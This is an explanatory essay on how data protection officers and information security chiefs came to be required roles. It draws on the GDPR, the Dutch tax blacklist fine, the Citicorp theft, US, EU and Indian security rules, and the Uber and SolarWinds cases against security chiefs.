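| Step | Who decides | What the DPO can do | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operations director proposes the software | Management decides whether to carry out an impact assessment | Advise that the law requires one | The advice, and the reasons if management disagrees |
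| Staff carry out the assessment | Management chooses the method and whether to use outside help | Advise on both and suggest safeguards | The assessment, including the advice |
| Management decides whether to go ahead | Management | Say whether the plan is lawful, and take any dissent to the board | Written reasons for rejecting advice |
| A high risk remains | The chain must consult the regulator before starting | Act as the regulator's contact point | The consultation and any written advice from the regulator |
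| The clinics use the software | Management | Check that the clinics apply the safeguards | The DPO's findings |

The DPO might advise the chain to leave visits to its mental health clinic out of the predictions, and to send reminders instead of double-booking. Management agrees to leave out the visits but keeps double-booking because earlier reminders made little difference, and it records that reason in the assessment. If a patient later complains about losing an appointment, the regulator can read the DPO's advice and management's reason for rejecting part of it.

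Written reasons for rejecting the DPO's advice give that advice much of its force, since managers know that a regulator may read them. But Articles 37 to 39 do not expressly require written reasons. The Working Party recommends them, while the law requires only that the controller ask for the DPO's advice on a data protection impact assessment and be able to demonstrate that it complies. The record is weakest when management decides, against the DPO's advice, that it does not need an assessment. There is then no assessment in which to explain why, and the only trace may be an email.

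Managers at the Dutch tax administration did not ask for advice at all. The administration kept a blacklist, known as FSV, of people it suspected of fraud. Many entries were wrong, and being on the list often had serious consequences. According to an investigation report published by the Eerste Kamer (2023), the Dutch Senate, the administration had assessed the system in a document dated 21 January 2019. On 26 November 2019, a management team adopted an updated version and ordered a replacement for the system. Journalists began asking about the blacklist in early February 2020, but the press office and the administration's privacy officer did not receive the document until 20 February.

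According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the assessment had concluded that the system broke the rules and needed replacing because it could harm people. Management then decided to develop a new application, again without consulting the DPO. In April 2022 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed fines totalling €3.7 million, most of them for the blacklist itself. They included a separate fine of €450,000 for waiting more than a year to ask the DPO for advice, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022).

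The underlying problem persisted after the fine. In December 2024 the regulator urgently advised the tax administration to rethink and strengthen its privacy organisation, and in March 2026 the regulator was still reassessing that organisation, according to its letter *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

### Independence, and the case for a veto

The GDPR's rules on DPOs protect candour. A DPO who took no part in a decision has no reason to defend it afterwards. DPOs can also give unwelcome opinions plainly because they cannot lose their jobs for doing so, and employees can raise problems with them in confidence.

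The conflict-of-interest rules also distance the DPO from decisions. They exclude the heads of IT and marketing from the role, and these managers are often the first to hear about a new use of data. A DPO with no other role in the business may hear about it only if a colleague mentions it. To address this, the Working Party recommends that DPOs regularly attend meetings of senior and middle managers. That works if managers discuss new projects there and invite the DPO.

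Before the GDPR applied, some people feared that DPOs would have too much power. SCL's *Article 29 Working Party Guidance on Data Protection Officers* (December 2016) described "visions of dictatorial DPOs" who would harm their employers' business. The Dutch case suggests the opposite worry, that DPOs have too little power, and offers an argument for letting them veto unlawful processing. The organisation gains from a risky use of data, while the people in the database bear most of the harm, such as a wrongful fraud label that a fine three years later does not undo. A veto would also force managers to involve DPOs early, since they could not start without the DPO's consent.

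There are good reasons not to give DPOs a veto, however. A DPO who could block a project would soon be negotiating its terms, and would then have to monitor terms they had helped to set. X-FAB and the Berlin fine both concern this conflict of interest. A veto would also blur liability, since the controller would answer for choices it did not fully control, and managers could treat the DPO's consent as proof that a project was lawful. Employers choose their own DPOs, and would have a stronger reason to pick one who would defer to them. Staff who feared a refusal might describe their projects less openly.

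A veto would not necessarily have helped in the Dutch case either, because managers who fail to ask for advice can also fail to ask for consent. A less drastic change would require management to wait for the DPO's written advice and the board itself to sign any decision to reject it. That would leave the decision with the controller and make the DPO harder to bypass. It would still depend on the supervisory authority reading the file, because the authority, unlike the DPO, can stop the processing.

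## How did breaches and sector rules make the information security chief a required post?

German law created the company data protection officer before the profession existed. Companies, by contrast, created the information security chief themselves, often in response to a theft, and US regulators began requiring the post later, one industry at a time. The first rules required little. In 2003 a mortgage lender could satisfy the federal rule by telling an employee to coordinate security. Today, if the lender holds a New York licence, its chief executive must sign a yearly statement on whether it met the state's security rule.

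### The Citicorp theft and the first CISO

In 1994 Citibank, the main subsidiary of Citicorp, let its corporate customers send money to other banks through a computer system in Parsippany, New Jersey. Two of the customer's employees had to authenticate each transfer with separate IDs and passwords, according to the House of Lords' *R v Governor of Brixton Prison, ex parte Levin* (1997), a judgment on the extradition of one of the thieves who exploited the system. The bank's computers then processed the payment automatically. The check worked only if no outsider had both sets of passwords.

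Between June and October, Vladimir Levin, a Russian software engineer, used a terminal in St Petersburg to make 40 transfers totalling $10.7 million from Citibank customers' accounts to accounts in seven countries (Harmon, 1995, *Hacking Theft of $10 Million From Citibank Revealed*, Los Angeles Times). Citibank said it had recovered all but $400,000. Its security system noticed the first fraudulent transfers too late to warn the banks that received them. The bank then monitored later transfers while the FBI tried to trace them, so much of the $10.7 million probably moved while the bank was watching.

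British police arrested Levin at Stansted Airport in March 1995. He fought extradition for two years, then pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and admitted stealing $3.7 million. A US court sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to repay $240,015, according to *The CitiBank Cyber Heist 30 Years On* (2024) by ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security professionals.

The public learned of the theft in August 1995, and only because the United States had to file court papers to extradite Levin. Eugene Schultz, a security expert quoted by Harmon, estimated that intruders stole more than $1 million in nearly three dozen cases a year in Europe and the United States. He said banks kept quiet because they feared bad publicity. Their silence also meant that nobody could check his estimate.

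Before newspapers reported the breach, Citicorp's board told the chief executive to find a security executive, and a recruiter phoned Steve Katz in early 1995. Katz had run the security department at another bank, Morgan Guaranty, since 1984, so the work itself was not new. But the Citicorp job "was going to be called chief information security officer", he recalled in an interview that ISC2 quoted after his death in 2023, and he believed that no company had used the title before.

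In SecurityWeek's *Steve Katz, the World’s First CISO*, Katz described his first months in the job. He visited Citicorp's 20 biggest customers around the world to explain what had happened and what the bank was changing. By his account, none of them left. He also built a team of about 600 full-time and part-time staff, more than a $400,000 loss would justify. The board was protecting the bank's reputation with customers who could move their money elsewhere, and it chose someone who could speak to them.

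Katz came to think that many later companies had put the job in the wrong place. Most CISOs report to the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs a company's computer systems. A CIO wants new systems running soon, and security checks slow them down. When the two disagree, the CISO is arguing with someone who can fire them. Katz told SecurityWeek that when a CIO threatened to fire him, he replied that the CIO could do so only after Katz had spoken to the board. SecurityWeek warns that the story may be apocryphal. Katz had more bargaining power than most security chiefs because Citicorp's board had ordered the creation of his post.

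In 1999 Katz also helped found FS-ISAC, a network through which financial firms warn each other about attacks, according to FS-ISAC (2023). His contacts at other banks were useful because a method that worked against Citibank could also work against those banks.

### Hiring after a breach

Other companies followed Citicorp's example over the next two decades. Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, hired a chief security officer from outside after a breach in 2009 and made the new officer part of top management. The retailer Neiman Marcus hired its first CISO after malware on its tills exposed 350,000 cards.

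The best-known case is Target, the American retailer. In late 2013 thieves infected its tills with malware and stole data on more than 40 million payment cards and personal data on 70 million customers. The company spent $148 million on its response, and its chief executive and CIO resigned. In 2014 it hired its first CISO, again from outside. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, quote the announcement, which made the new officer responsible for "taking steps to avoid a repeat" of the breach. Target already had people working on security, but the breach gave it a reason to put one senior person in charge of them and to announce this publicly.

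Karanja and Rosso searched a news database for companies that announced hiring a CISO or someone with an equivalent title between 2010 and 2014, and found 55. The yearly number rose from 4 in 2010 to 19 in 2014. Of the 55 posts, 35 were new, and companies filled 44 from outside. Karanja and Rosso suggest that firms hired outsiders because they either lacked suitable people or wanted someone with no ties to the old way of working.

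New posts also ranked higher. Of the 35 people hired into new posts, 20 reported to the chief executive and 6 to the CIO. Of the 19 who took over an existing post, 6 reported to the chief executive and 10 to the CIO. Karanja and Rosso argue that a company finds it politically easier to give a post high rank when creating it than to raise its rank later.

The sample probably exaggerates both the number of new posts and their rank. Karanja and Rosso searched for announcements containing "new" or "create", which favours newly created jobs, and a company is more likely to issue a press release about an executive who reports to the chief executive than about a manager in the IT department. They cite a 2007 study of large firms in which most CISOs reported to the CIO, directly or through someone else, and SecurityWeek still described that as the most common arrangement in its interview with Katz.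 Some of the 55 hires followed a breach, as at Heartland and Target, but their study does not establish how many.

Announcing a new security chief can be useful to a company whatever the officer goes on to do. Karanja and Rosso describe the press release as a signal to customers and investors that the company is committed to change. The announcement costs less than replacing every till in the country, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is doing that too.

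### How notification laws made breaches public

Citibank's customers happened to learn of the 1994 theft through a court case. From 1 July 2003, a California law required businesses and state agencies to notify California residents when an unauthorised person had acquired certain unencrypted personal data about them, such as a name together with a social security number.

The law's effect on the rest of the country became clear in 2005, after ChoicePoint, a company that sold information about consumers, found that it had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required it to. Officials in other states asked why their residents had not been notified, and ChoicePoint then wrote to more than 100,000 other people. Most states soon passed similar laws, and Alabama became the last of the fifty to do so in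 2018.

These laws did not mention security chiefs, but they made breaches more expensive for companies. A retailer that lost a million customer records now had to pay for a million notices, and often for lawyers and credit monitoring as well. The laws exempted encrypted data, which gave security staff a concrete argument for spending money. The theft of a laptop could make the news if its disk was unencrypted, but otherwise it usually led only to an insurance claim.

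Notification laws probably encouraged companies to appoint CISOs, but their effect is hard to separate from that of online shopping, organised card theft and sector rules, which all grew over the same period.

Requirements to notify regulators came later. New York's financial firms must report a serious incident to their regulator within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Since 2024, lenders and other firms under the FTC's security rule have had to report a breach involving at least 500 consumers to the commission within 30 days of discovering it. The regulator can then ask what the person named to run security had been doing before the breach.

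### A certificate for the profession

Employers looking for a security chief in the 1990s had few ways to judge candidates. In November 1988, a computer security group within the Data Processing Management Association, an American professional body, brought together several organisations that wanted a common certificate not tied to any company's products. They founded ISC2 in 1989. Its committees spent the next three years agreeing on what a security professional should know, and it launched the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certificate in 1994.

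ISC2 links the CISSP certificate to the Citibank theft, which happened in the same year. The theft gave employers a reason to want the certificate, but it cannot have prompted its creation, since ISC2 had finished the first version of the syllabus by 1992. Katz became a CISSP in 1994, before he went to Citicorp. Karanja and Rosso found that many of the CISOs in their sample held a CISSP or another industry certificate, and they suggest that certificates served as a measure of skill in a job with a short history.

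The CISSP has an exam and normally requires five years of relevant work, so it gives an employer more information than course attendance would. But it is a general security qualification, and passing the exam does not show that someone can persuade a board to spend money, which Katz considered the centre of the job. No US rule described below requires the CISSP or any other particular certificate, though several require a "qualified" person.

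### The first US mandates, 2001 to 2003

Between 2001 and 2003, federal agencies and Congress issued four sets of rules that required someone to be responsible for information security. Two of them came from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which required the FTC and other federal agencies to set security standards for the financial firms they supervised.

The bank regulators acted first. Their joint guidelines of 2001, now called the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards, require the bank's board or one of its committees to approve the written security programme and oversee it, which includes "assigning specific responsibility for its implementation". Management must report to the board at least once a year. The guidelines do not specify a title or qualifications for the responsible person.

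The FTC's Safeguards Rule followed in 2002 and took effect on 23 May 2003. It covered financial businesses outside the bank regulators' reach, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. The rule required firms to designate "an employee or employees to coordinate" their information security programs, according to an extract from the old regulation that the Federal Trade Commission (2019) attached to a court filing. A firm could therefore name several people, and none of them had to report to the board. The FTC later argued that these coordinators must have had some security training, because the rule also required firms to test and adjust their safeguards. That inference is generous, since some firms might have named whoever managed their computers, regardless of training.

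Congress demanded more of the government's own agencies. The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 17 December 2002 required each agency to have a "senior agency information security officer". The officer must "possess professional qualifications, including training and experience", according to the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2008). Information security must be the officer's primary duty, and the officer must head an office with the mission and resources to help the agency comply. Congress rewrote the act in 2014 and moved these requirements to a new section, but the current text on govinfo, a website that publishes federal law, still requires the same professional qualifications.

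FISMA dealt with expertise and resources fifteen years before New York's rule did. It also wrote into law the reporting line that Katz objected to. The security officer's job is to carry out the CIO's security responsibilities, and the CIO, not the security officer, reports each year to the agency head on how well the security programme is working.

The health rule is the shortest of the four. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), published on 20 February 2003, covers electronic health information held by hospitals, doctors, insurers and, since 2013, their contractors. Each must "identify the security official who is responsible for the development and implementation" of the required policies. This wording is still in force, as shown in *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, the US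 government's online code of regulations.

The rule does not require expertise, a budget or a report to the board, so a two-dentist practice can name one of the dentists. A large hospital can name its CISO and divide the work among several people, but the rule's singular "the security official" limits how far it can divide responsibility. The Military Health System's *Assigned Responsibility* (2014), guidance for the US armed forces' hospitals and clinics, allows several people to hold security duties but requires "a single individual" to have overall final responsibility.

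The eCFR's *§ 164.530 Administrative requirements*, part of HIPAA's separate privacy rules, requires a "privacy official" with duties parallel to the security official's. In a small clinic the same person often holds both posts. Unlike the GDPR, HIPAA does not protect either official from instructions or dismissal, and it makes both responsible for writing and carrying out policy.

The US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much more detailed Security Rule in January 2025. It has since moved the final version's expected date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). For now, a hospital's duty to name a security official is the same as in 2003.

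### From a name to a signature, 2017 to 2023

New York's financial regulator went much further in a rule that took effect on 1 March 2017. Firms had to name a "qualified individual" to run their security programme, and the rule gave that person the title of chief information security officer (CISO). From the start, the CISO had to report to the board in writing every year, and firms had to employ or hire enough qualified security staff.

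Unlike the four earlier rules, New York's required each firm to certify to the regulator, by 15 February 2018 and every year after that, that it "is in compliance" with the rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had already similarly required chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports.

The original 2017 certificate stated that a firm "is in compliance", which could be read literally to mean on the day of signing, so a firm that had fixed its problems the week before could sign. It also had no option for a firm that was mostly compliant or wanted to admit a failure. To address these problems, the New York State Department of Financial Services amended the rule in 2023 so that a firm must either certify material compliance for the whole previous year or admit a failure. The amendment also introduced the double signature, where previously one from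 the chair of the board or a senior officer was enough.

The word "material" leaves a good deal to judgement. The same amendment makes a material failure to comply for any 24-hour period a violation. If a lender leaves one old server for two weeks without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, its chief executive must decide whether that was a material failure. The CISO, who knows what was on the server, has an interest in answering truthfully but also in not making the security team look careless.

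The amendment also expanded the CISO's yearly report. The 2017 text required the report to cover the security programme and its material risks. The current text also requires plans for fixing material inadequacies, so the board sees which fixes to fund as well as what the problems are. The section's title changed from "Chief information security officer" to "Cybersecurity governance" because it now also covers the board's oversight duties.

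The amendment's requirements took effect in stages. The last two, on multi-factor authentication and keeping an inventory of computer systems, began on 1 November 2025, and firms first had to certify compliance with them in the filing due on 15 April 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025).

The FTC revised its own rule between New York's two versions. The revised rule replaced the coordinators of 2002 with one person, requiring firms to designate "a qualified individual responsible for overseeing and implementing your information security program". After a six-month postponement, firms had to comply from June 2023.

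How qualified this person must be depends on the firm. The FTC explained that someone running security for a small, simple system needs less training than someone protecting a large, complex one. As in New York, a senior member of staff must supervise anyone from outside the firm who fills the role. The car dealers' association objected that this supervisor would have to be a security expert too, which would defeat the purpose of hiring one from outside. The commission disagreed, saying that managers with little technical knowledge often supervise technical staff.

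The FTC's Qualified Individual must report in writing at least once a year to the board, or to a senior officer if there is no board. Under the eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, the report must cover the state of the programme, the firm's compliance with the rule, test results, security events and recommended changes. Firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers need not report, but they must still name a Qualified Individual. The FTC's rule does not require anyone to certify compliance to the commission.

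Both rules let the named person approve exceptions to security requirements, a power that a European data protection officer lacks. Under the FTC's rule, a firm that does not want to use multi-factor authentication needs its Qualified Individual's written approval for an alternative that is at least as secure. It also needs the individual's approval for alternatives to encryption. New York's CISO has similar powers, but the 2023 amendment ended the CISO's power to approve a substitute for encrypting data sent over outside networks.

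This amounts to a limited veto. If a sales director complains that a second login step annoys the staff, the lender cannot lawfully drop it unless the CISO approves a substitute in writing. That approval will be on file if thieves later get in through that login, so the CISO has a personal reason to refuse a weak substitute, even under rules that penalise only the firm. Later cases against security chiefs have strengthened that reason.

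In 2003, a hypothetical New York mortgage lender with 150 employees and 40,000 customers could have asked its office manager to coordinate security and heard nothing further. By 2018 it needed a qualified CISO, a yearly report to the board and a certificate for the state. Since 2023 the federal rule has also required a Qualified Individual, but the CISO can fill that role and reuse much of the board report. The chief executive now signs the state certificate with the CISO each April. Each step added someone who would have to know about a problem and could not easily deny it later.

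These requirements developed unevenly across sectors. Bank boards were supposed to receive yearly reports starting in 2001, and federal agencies had to appoint qualified officers starting in 2002. Hospitals, which hold some of the most sensitive data, still only have to name someone. New York combined requirements that had existed separately and added a signed statement.

### Duties on the board, or only on disclosure

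European cybersecurity law starts with an organisation's top management. The NIS2 directive, adopted in December 2022, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline.

Article 20 puts the duty on the management body, meaning the board or top executives who direct the organisation. They must approve its measures for managing cybersecurity risk, oversee how it carries them out, and take training. They "can be held liable for infringements". If an authority's other measures against one of the most important organisations fail, it can ask for the chief executive to be temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions.

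Article 20 of NIS2 does not require a CISO. A hospital group covered by the directive must have a data protection officer under the GDPR, but NIS2 lets the group decide who runs security. National laws may require more. A 2024 Commission regulation does require more of cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses, which must have at least one person who reports directly to the management body on security.

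There is a good argument for making the board liable, because it controls the budget. If a security chief asks for money and the board refuses, the failure is the board's. But directors rarely know enough to judge whether a measure is adequate, and a short training course will not change that. They depend on someone below them to tell them the truth, and the directive does little to establish or protect that role.

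The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a lighter approach in July 2023. Its rules require public companies to disclose how they manage cybersecurity risk but don't prescribe how to manage it. A company's annual report must describe how its board oversees these risks, which management positions or committees are responsible for them, and what "relevant expertise" those people have. The company must also disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

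These rules allow a listed company to have no CISO, provided it does not claim to have one. The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to disclose whether any directors had cybersecurity expertise, but it left that requirement out of the final rules.

Disclosure can still lead a company to appoint a CISO. Few finance directors would want to tell investors that no particular person is in charge of security, and naming an experienced CISO is an easy way to avoid that. But the pressure is on what the company can write, and a paragraph about a CISO with twenty years of experience reads the same whether the CISO briefs the chief executive weekly or has not met the board since being hired.

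### India's answer to the reporting problem

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, addresses the conflict Katz described more directly than any of the US rules do. Its directions on information technology governance, issued in November 2023 and in force since April 2024, apply to most banks and to larger non-bank lenders. Each must designate a sufficiently senior executive with the necessary technical background as its CISO.

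The CISO must not report directly to the head of IT or have business targets. The bank must appoint the CISO for a reasonable minimum term and staff the CISO's office adequately. The CISO must present a review of the bank's cyber risks and preparedness to the board or one of its committees at least every quarter, four times as often as New York requires.

These provisions resemble the GDPR's rules on conflicts of interest, but they separate an Indian CISO only from the people whose projects security might delay. The CISO still takes part in running the bank's defences, whereas a data protection officer must stay out of decisions about how the organisation uses data. A bank could comply on paper by having the CISO report to a risk executive who always sides with IT. But the CISO would still have a regular hearing before the board, which often depended on the CIO's goodwill in the American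 companies that Katz criticised.

### What each rule requires

The table shows the rules in force, plus the FTC's original wording for comparison. "Not stated" means the rule has no express requirement for the officer or the security function, even if a general duty to keep data safe might imply one.

| Rule | Named person | Expertise | Resources | Report to the board | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
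| US bank guidelines (2001) | The board assigns responsibility | Not stated | Not stated | At least yearly | None |
| FTC Safeguards Rule, original (2002) | One or more coordinators | Not stated | Not stated | None | None |
| FISMA, US federal agencies (2002, rewritten 2014) | Senior agency information security officer | Professional qualifications | An office with the mission and resources to help the agency comply | No board; the CIO reports yearly to the agency head | None |
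| HIPAA Security Rule (2003) | One security official | Not stated | Not stated | None | None |
| New York, 23 NYCRR 500 (2017, amended 2023) | CISO | Must be qualified | Enough qualified staff; the board confirms that resources are sufficient | In writing, at least yearly | Highest-ranking executive and CISO, every year |
| FTC Safeguards Rule, revised (2021) | One Qualified Individual | Must be qualified, to a level that suits the firm | Enough qualified staff | In writing, at least yearly, except at firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers | None |
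| EU NIS2 directive, Article 20 (2022) | None; the duty falls on the management body | Training for members of the management body | Not stated | The management body approves and oversees the measures | None |
| SEC disclosure rules (2023) | None; companies disclose who is responsible | Companies describe it | Not stated | Companies describe how the board oversees the risk | No separate one, but executives and directors sign the annual report |
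| Reserve Bank of India directions (2023) | CISO, outside the head of IT's reporting line | Technical background and expertise | An adequately staffed office | At least quarterly, to the board or a committee | None |

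## What happens to these officers after a breach?

The American rules that require a security chief mostly penalise the firm when it fails to comply. But in two prominent cases, US authorities used more general laws to pursue a security chief personally. Joe Sullivan of Uber, the ride-hailing company, was convicted of a felony. The SEC, the US securities regulator, sued Timothy Brown of SolarWinds, a software company, and dropped the case two years later.

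### Uber: the breach and the concealment

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used it to download information on tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC began investigating Uber's security. The next year Uber hired Sullivan, who had once worked in a federal prosecutors' unit for computer hacking, as its chief security officer. He helped answer the FTC's questions. According to *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on his conviction, he gave a presentation to FTC staff, testified about encryption and supervised at least two of Uber's official statements.

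Ten days after testifying in November 2016, Sullivan learned that hackers had broken into Uber again, using the same kind of key. They had taken the records of about 57 million users and drivers, including the unencrypted names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out".

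Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewarded outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed non-disclosure agreements that Sullivan had helped to draft, which falsely stated that they had taken nothing. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. But he kept the breach from Uber's general counsel and approved new statements to the FTC that the stored data were encrypted. In 2017 a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked what had happened, and Sullivan told him that the hackers had not stolen any data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach that November.

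In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of two felonies: obstructing the FTC's proceeding, and misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a felony and concealing it. The felony he concealed was the hackers' break-in. Uber had twice left the same kind of key where a hacker could find it, which looks like poor security, but neither charge depended on the quality of Uber's defences. If Sullivan had told the FTC about the breach within days, prosecutors would have had no case on either count.

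On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025 and again in an amended opinion that November. It held that a hacker must have permission at the moment of access, since otherwise extortionists could demand retroactive permission along with the ransom. The prosecution also had to prove that Sullivan knew hacking could bring more than a year in prison. This was easy to prove because, as a prosecutor, he had signed a plea agreement that mentioned a five-year maximum. A security chief without a legal background might have a better defence on this point.

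The ruling matters to other security chiefs mainly because it held that an officer can be guilty even when the duty to disclose belongs to the employer. Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide whether he was right. It relied instead on Uber's admission that the company had such a duty, and on the rule that a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty as if the duty were their own.

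The court also left open whether a bug bounty programme can authorise a researcher's access in advance. In his *Petition* (2026), Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges must tell juries that obstruction requires a "nexus", or connection, between the defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding. He argued that two other appeals courts require this instruction. The Ninth Circuit considered the connection implicit in the usual instructions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June (*Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands and the disagreement between the courts remains.

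In May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. The case was probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a data breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). Orrick said Sullivan got a break because the case was novel, and warned that the defendant in a similar case tomorrow would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis".

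### SolarWinds: what a company says about its security

In 2020 attackers, widely believed to be Russian intelligence officers, hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' main product, Orion, which potentially gave them access to thousands of the company's customers. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown, its CISO, alleging that they had misled investors about security in the company's public statements. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) describes the suit as the SEC's first cybersecurity action against an individual CISO.

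The SEC objected to a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its password rules, access controls and software development methods. It also objected to the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts, the risk warnings in its filings, and its first official report of the attack. Using a new legal theory, the SEC also argued that weak cybersecurity violated a law requiring listed companies to maintain adequate internal accounting controls.

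Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of these claims in July 2024. He considered the press releases, blog posts and podcasts "corporate puffery", too vague to support a fraud claim, and thought the SEC had judged the first report of the attack with hindsight. He held that accounting controls protect the integrity of a company's financial transactions and do not cover weaknesses in its source code. He let the SEC proceed only with its claims about access controls and passwords in the Security Statement. Investors could read that page, and the SEC had alleged a large gap between the page's promises and the company's practices.

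Those claims weakened as the evidence came in. In 2025 the SEC accepted, in a joint statement of facts, that SolarWinds had enforced password complexity and given staff access based on their roles. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the agency did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

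The 2024 ruling will make it harder for the SEC to treat poor security as an accounting offence, although a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. It also confirms that specific promises on a public web page can support a fraud claim against a company and its CISO. No court decided whether SolarWinds' promises were false, or whether Brown would have been responsible if they were.

### Who loses the job

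Most security chiefs will never be prosecuted, but many will worry about being fired. Sullivan lost his job over the concealment, while Brown was still SolarWinds' CISO when the SEC dropped its case, almost five years after the attack. Two examples can't show what usually happens, and the larger studies cover chief information officers (CIOs), who are often the CISO's boss.

In *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (2019), Banker and Feng tracked year-to-year changes of CIO at 348 firms. The firms came from the annual lists of 500 companies that the magazine InformationWeek published between 2008 and 2016. To isolate forced departures, they excluded CIOs who retired, died, were promoted or left because of a merger or acquisition.

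They also sorted breaches by cause. A system deficiency might be a badly designed website that showed customers each other's accounts, or an unpatched system that let hackers in. Criminal fraud included an employee selling records they could lawfully access for work. Human error included losing a laptop.

Chief information officers were more likely to leave after breaches caused by system deficiencies, but Banker and Feng found no such link for fraud or human error. Chief executives were more likely to leave after breaches caused by either system deficiencies or human error. Finance chiefs were no more likely to leave after any kind of breach. Banker and Feng conclude in LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, that managers take the blame for failures in the duties they directly control.

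Even after the exclusions, some of the remaining departures may not have been forced, since a CIO who left for a better job elsewhere could still count. The link between breaches and CIO departures may also partly reflect bad management, because a company that neglected its systems may have been about to replace its CIO anyway. The results do not transfer easily to CISOs, who usually control less. After a breach, a board might fire the CIO and keep the CISO who had warned about the problem, or do the reverse.

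Banker and Feng warn that firing an executive may be a symbolic gesture if the company does nothing to prevent another breach. But *The strategic role of CIOs in IT controls*, a study of 890 firms, found a possible benefit. Firms that disclosed weaknesses in their IT controls did not seem more likely to change their CIO, but those that did change were more likely to fix the weaknesses. This may be because a new CIO has no investment in the old system to defend. Or firms willing to replace an executive may also have been more willing to spend money on repairs, in which case the money may have mattered more than the new person.

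### The scapegoat argument

Many security chiefs fear being blamed for other people's decisions. The board sets the budget, and the chief executive decides how much delay and inconvenience to accept for the sake of security, but after a breach, customers and regulators focus on the security chief.

Dozens of CISOs have applied this argument to Uber, saying that Kalanick and Craig Clark, a company lawyer, in effect made Sullivan a scapegoat. Both men heard about the breach within six hours, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. At the sentencing, Orrick asked why prosecutors had not charged Kalanick, whom he called "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan", and the prosecutor declined to answer.

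Uber itself avoided prosecution. In July 2022 it accepted responsibility for its officers' part in the concealment, and the Justice Department counted the company's change of management in its favour (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Pact With DOJ Over Data Breach*, 2022). Uber had already settled with all fifty states over the breach for $148 million (Justice Department, *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement*, 2022).

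The blame for the concealment fell unevenly. But the scapegoat argument is mainly about officers who lack money and authority, and Sullivan had both. He could arrange a $100,000 payment and speak directly to the chief executive. Budget cuts did not force him to mislead the FTC. He also lied to a new chief executive, who made the truth public once he learned it. Judge Orrick doubted that the CISOs who defended Sullivan understood the facts.

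Brown's case fits the argument better. The SEC sued no other individual, even though it also objected to SolarWinds' SEC filings, which a CISO does not prepare alone. The agency did allege that Brown himself made false statements, but its later concessions weakened that claim.

Banker and Feng's results are partly evidence against the argument. Chief executives also lost their jobs, as Target's did, and boards did not seem to punish CIOs for an insider's fraud. A more direct test, which Banker and Feng did not run, would compare how often chief executives keep their jobs after a breach at companies with and without a CISO to dismiss.

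### The deterrence argument

Personal liability may also strengthen a security chief's position, because a CISO who tells the chief executive "I could go to prison for this" is harder to overrule than one who cites best practice. Andrew Dawson, who prosecuted Sullivan, said that a prison sentence would teach CISOs to do "what the law required" rather than what their company wanted. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had already led companies to lean towards disclosing breaches even where the law was unsettled. He was arguing for a light sentence, so he had a reason to say that companies had already changed.

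The threat of prosecution helps a CISO most when they have to refuse a request, such as one to hide a breach from a regulator. The refusal carries more weight because a chief executive who insists may share the legal risk. The threat helps much less with budgets, because running an understaffed security team is not a crime. New York's signature rule helps more here, since a CISO can refuse to certify compliance that the budget did not pay for.

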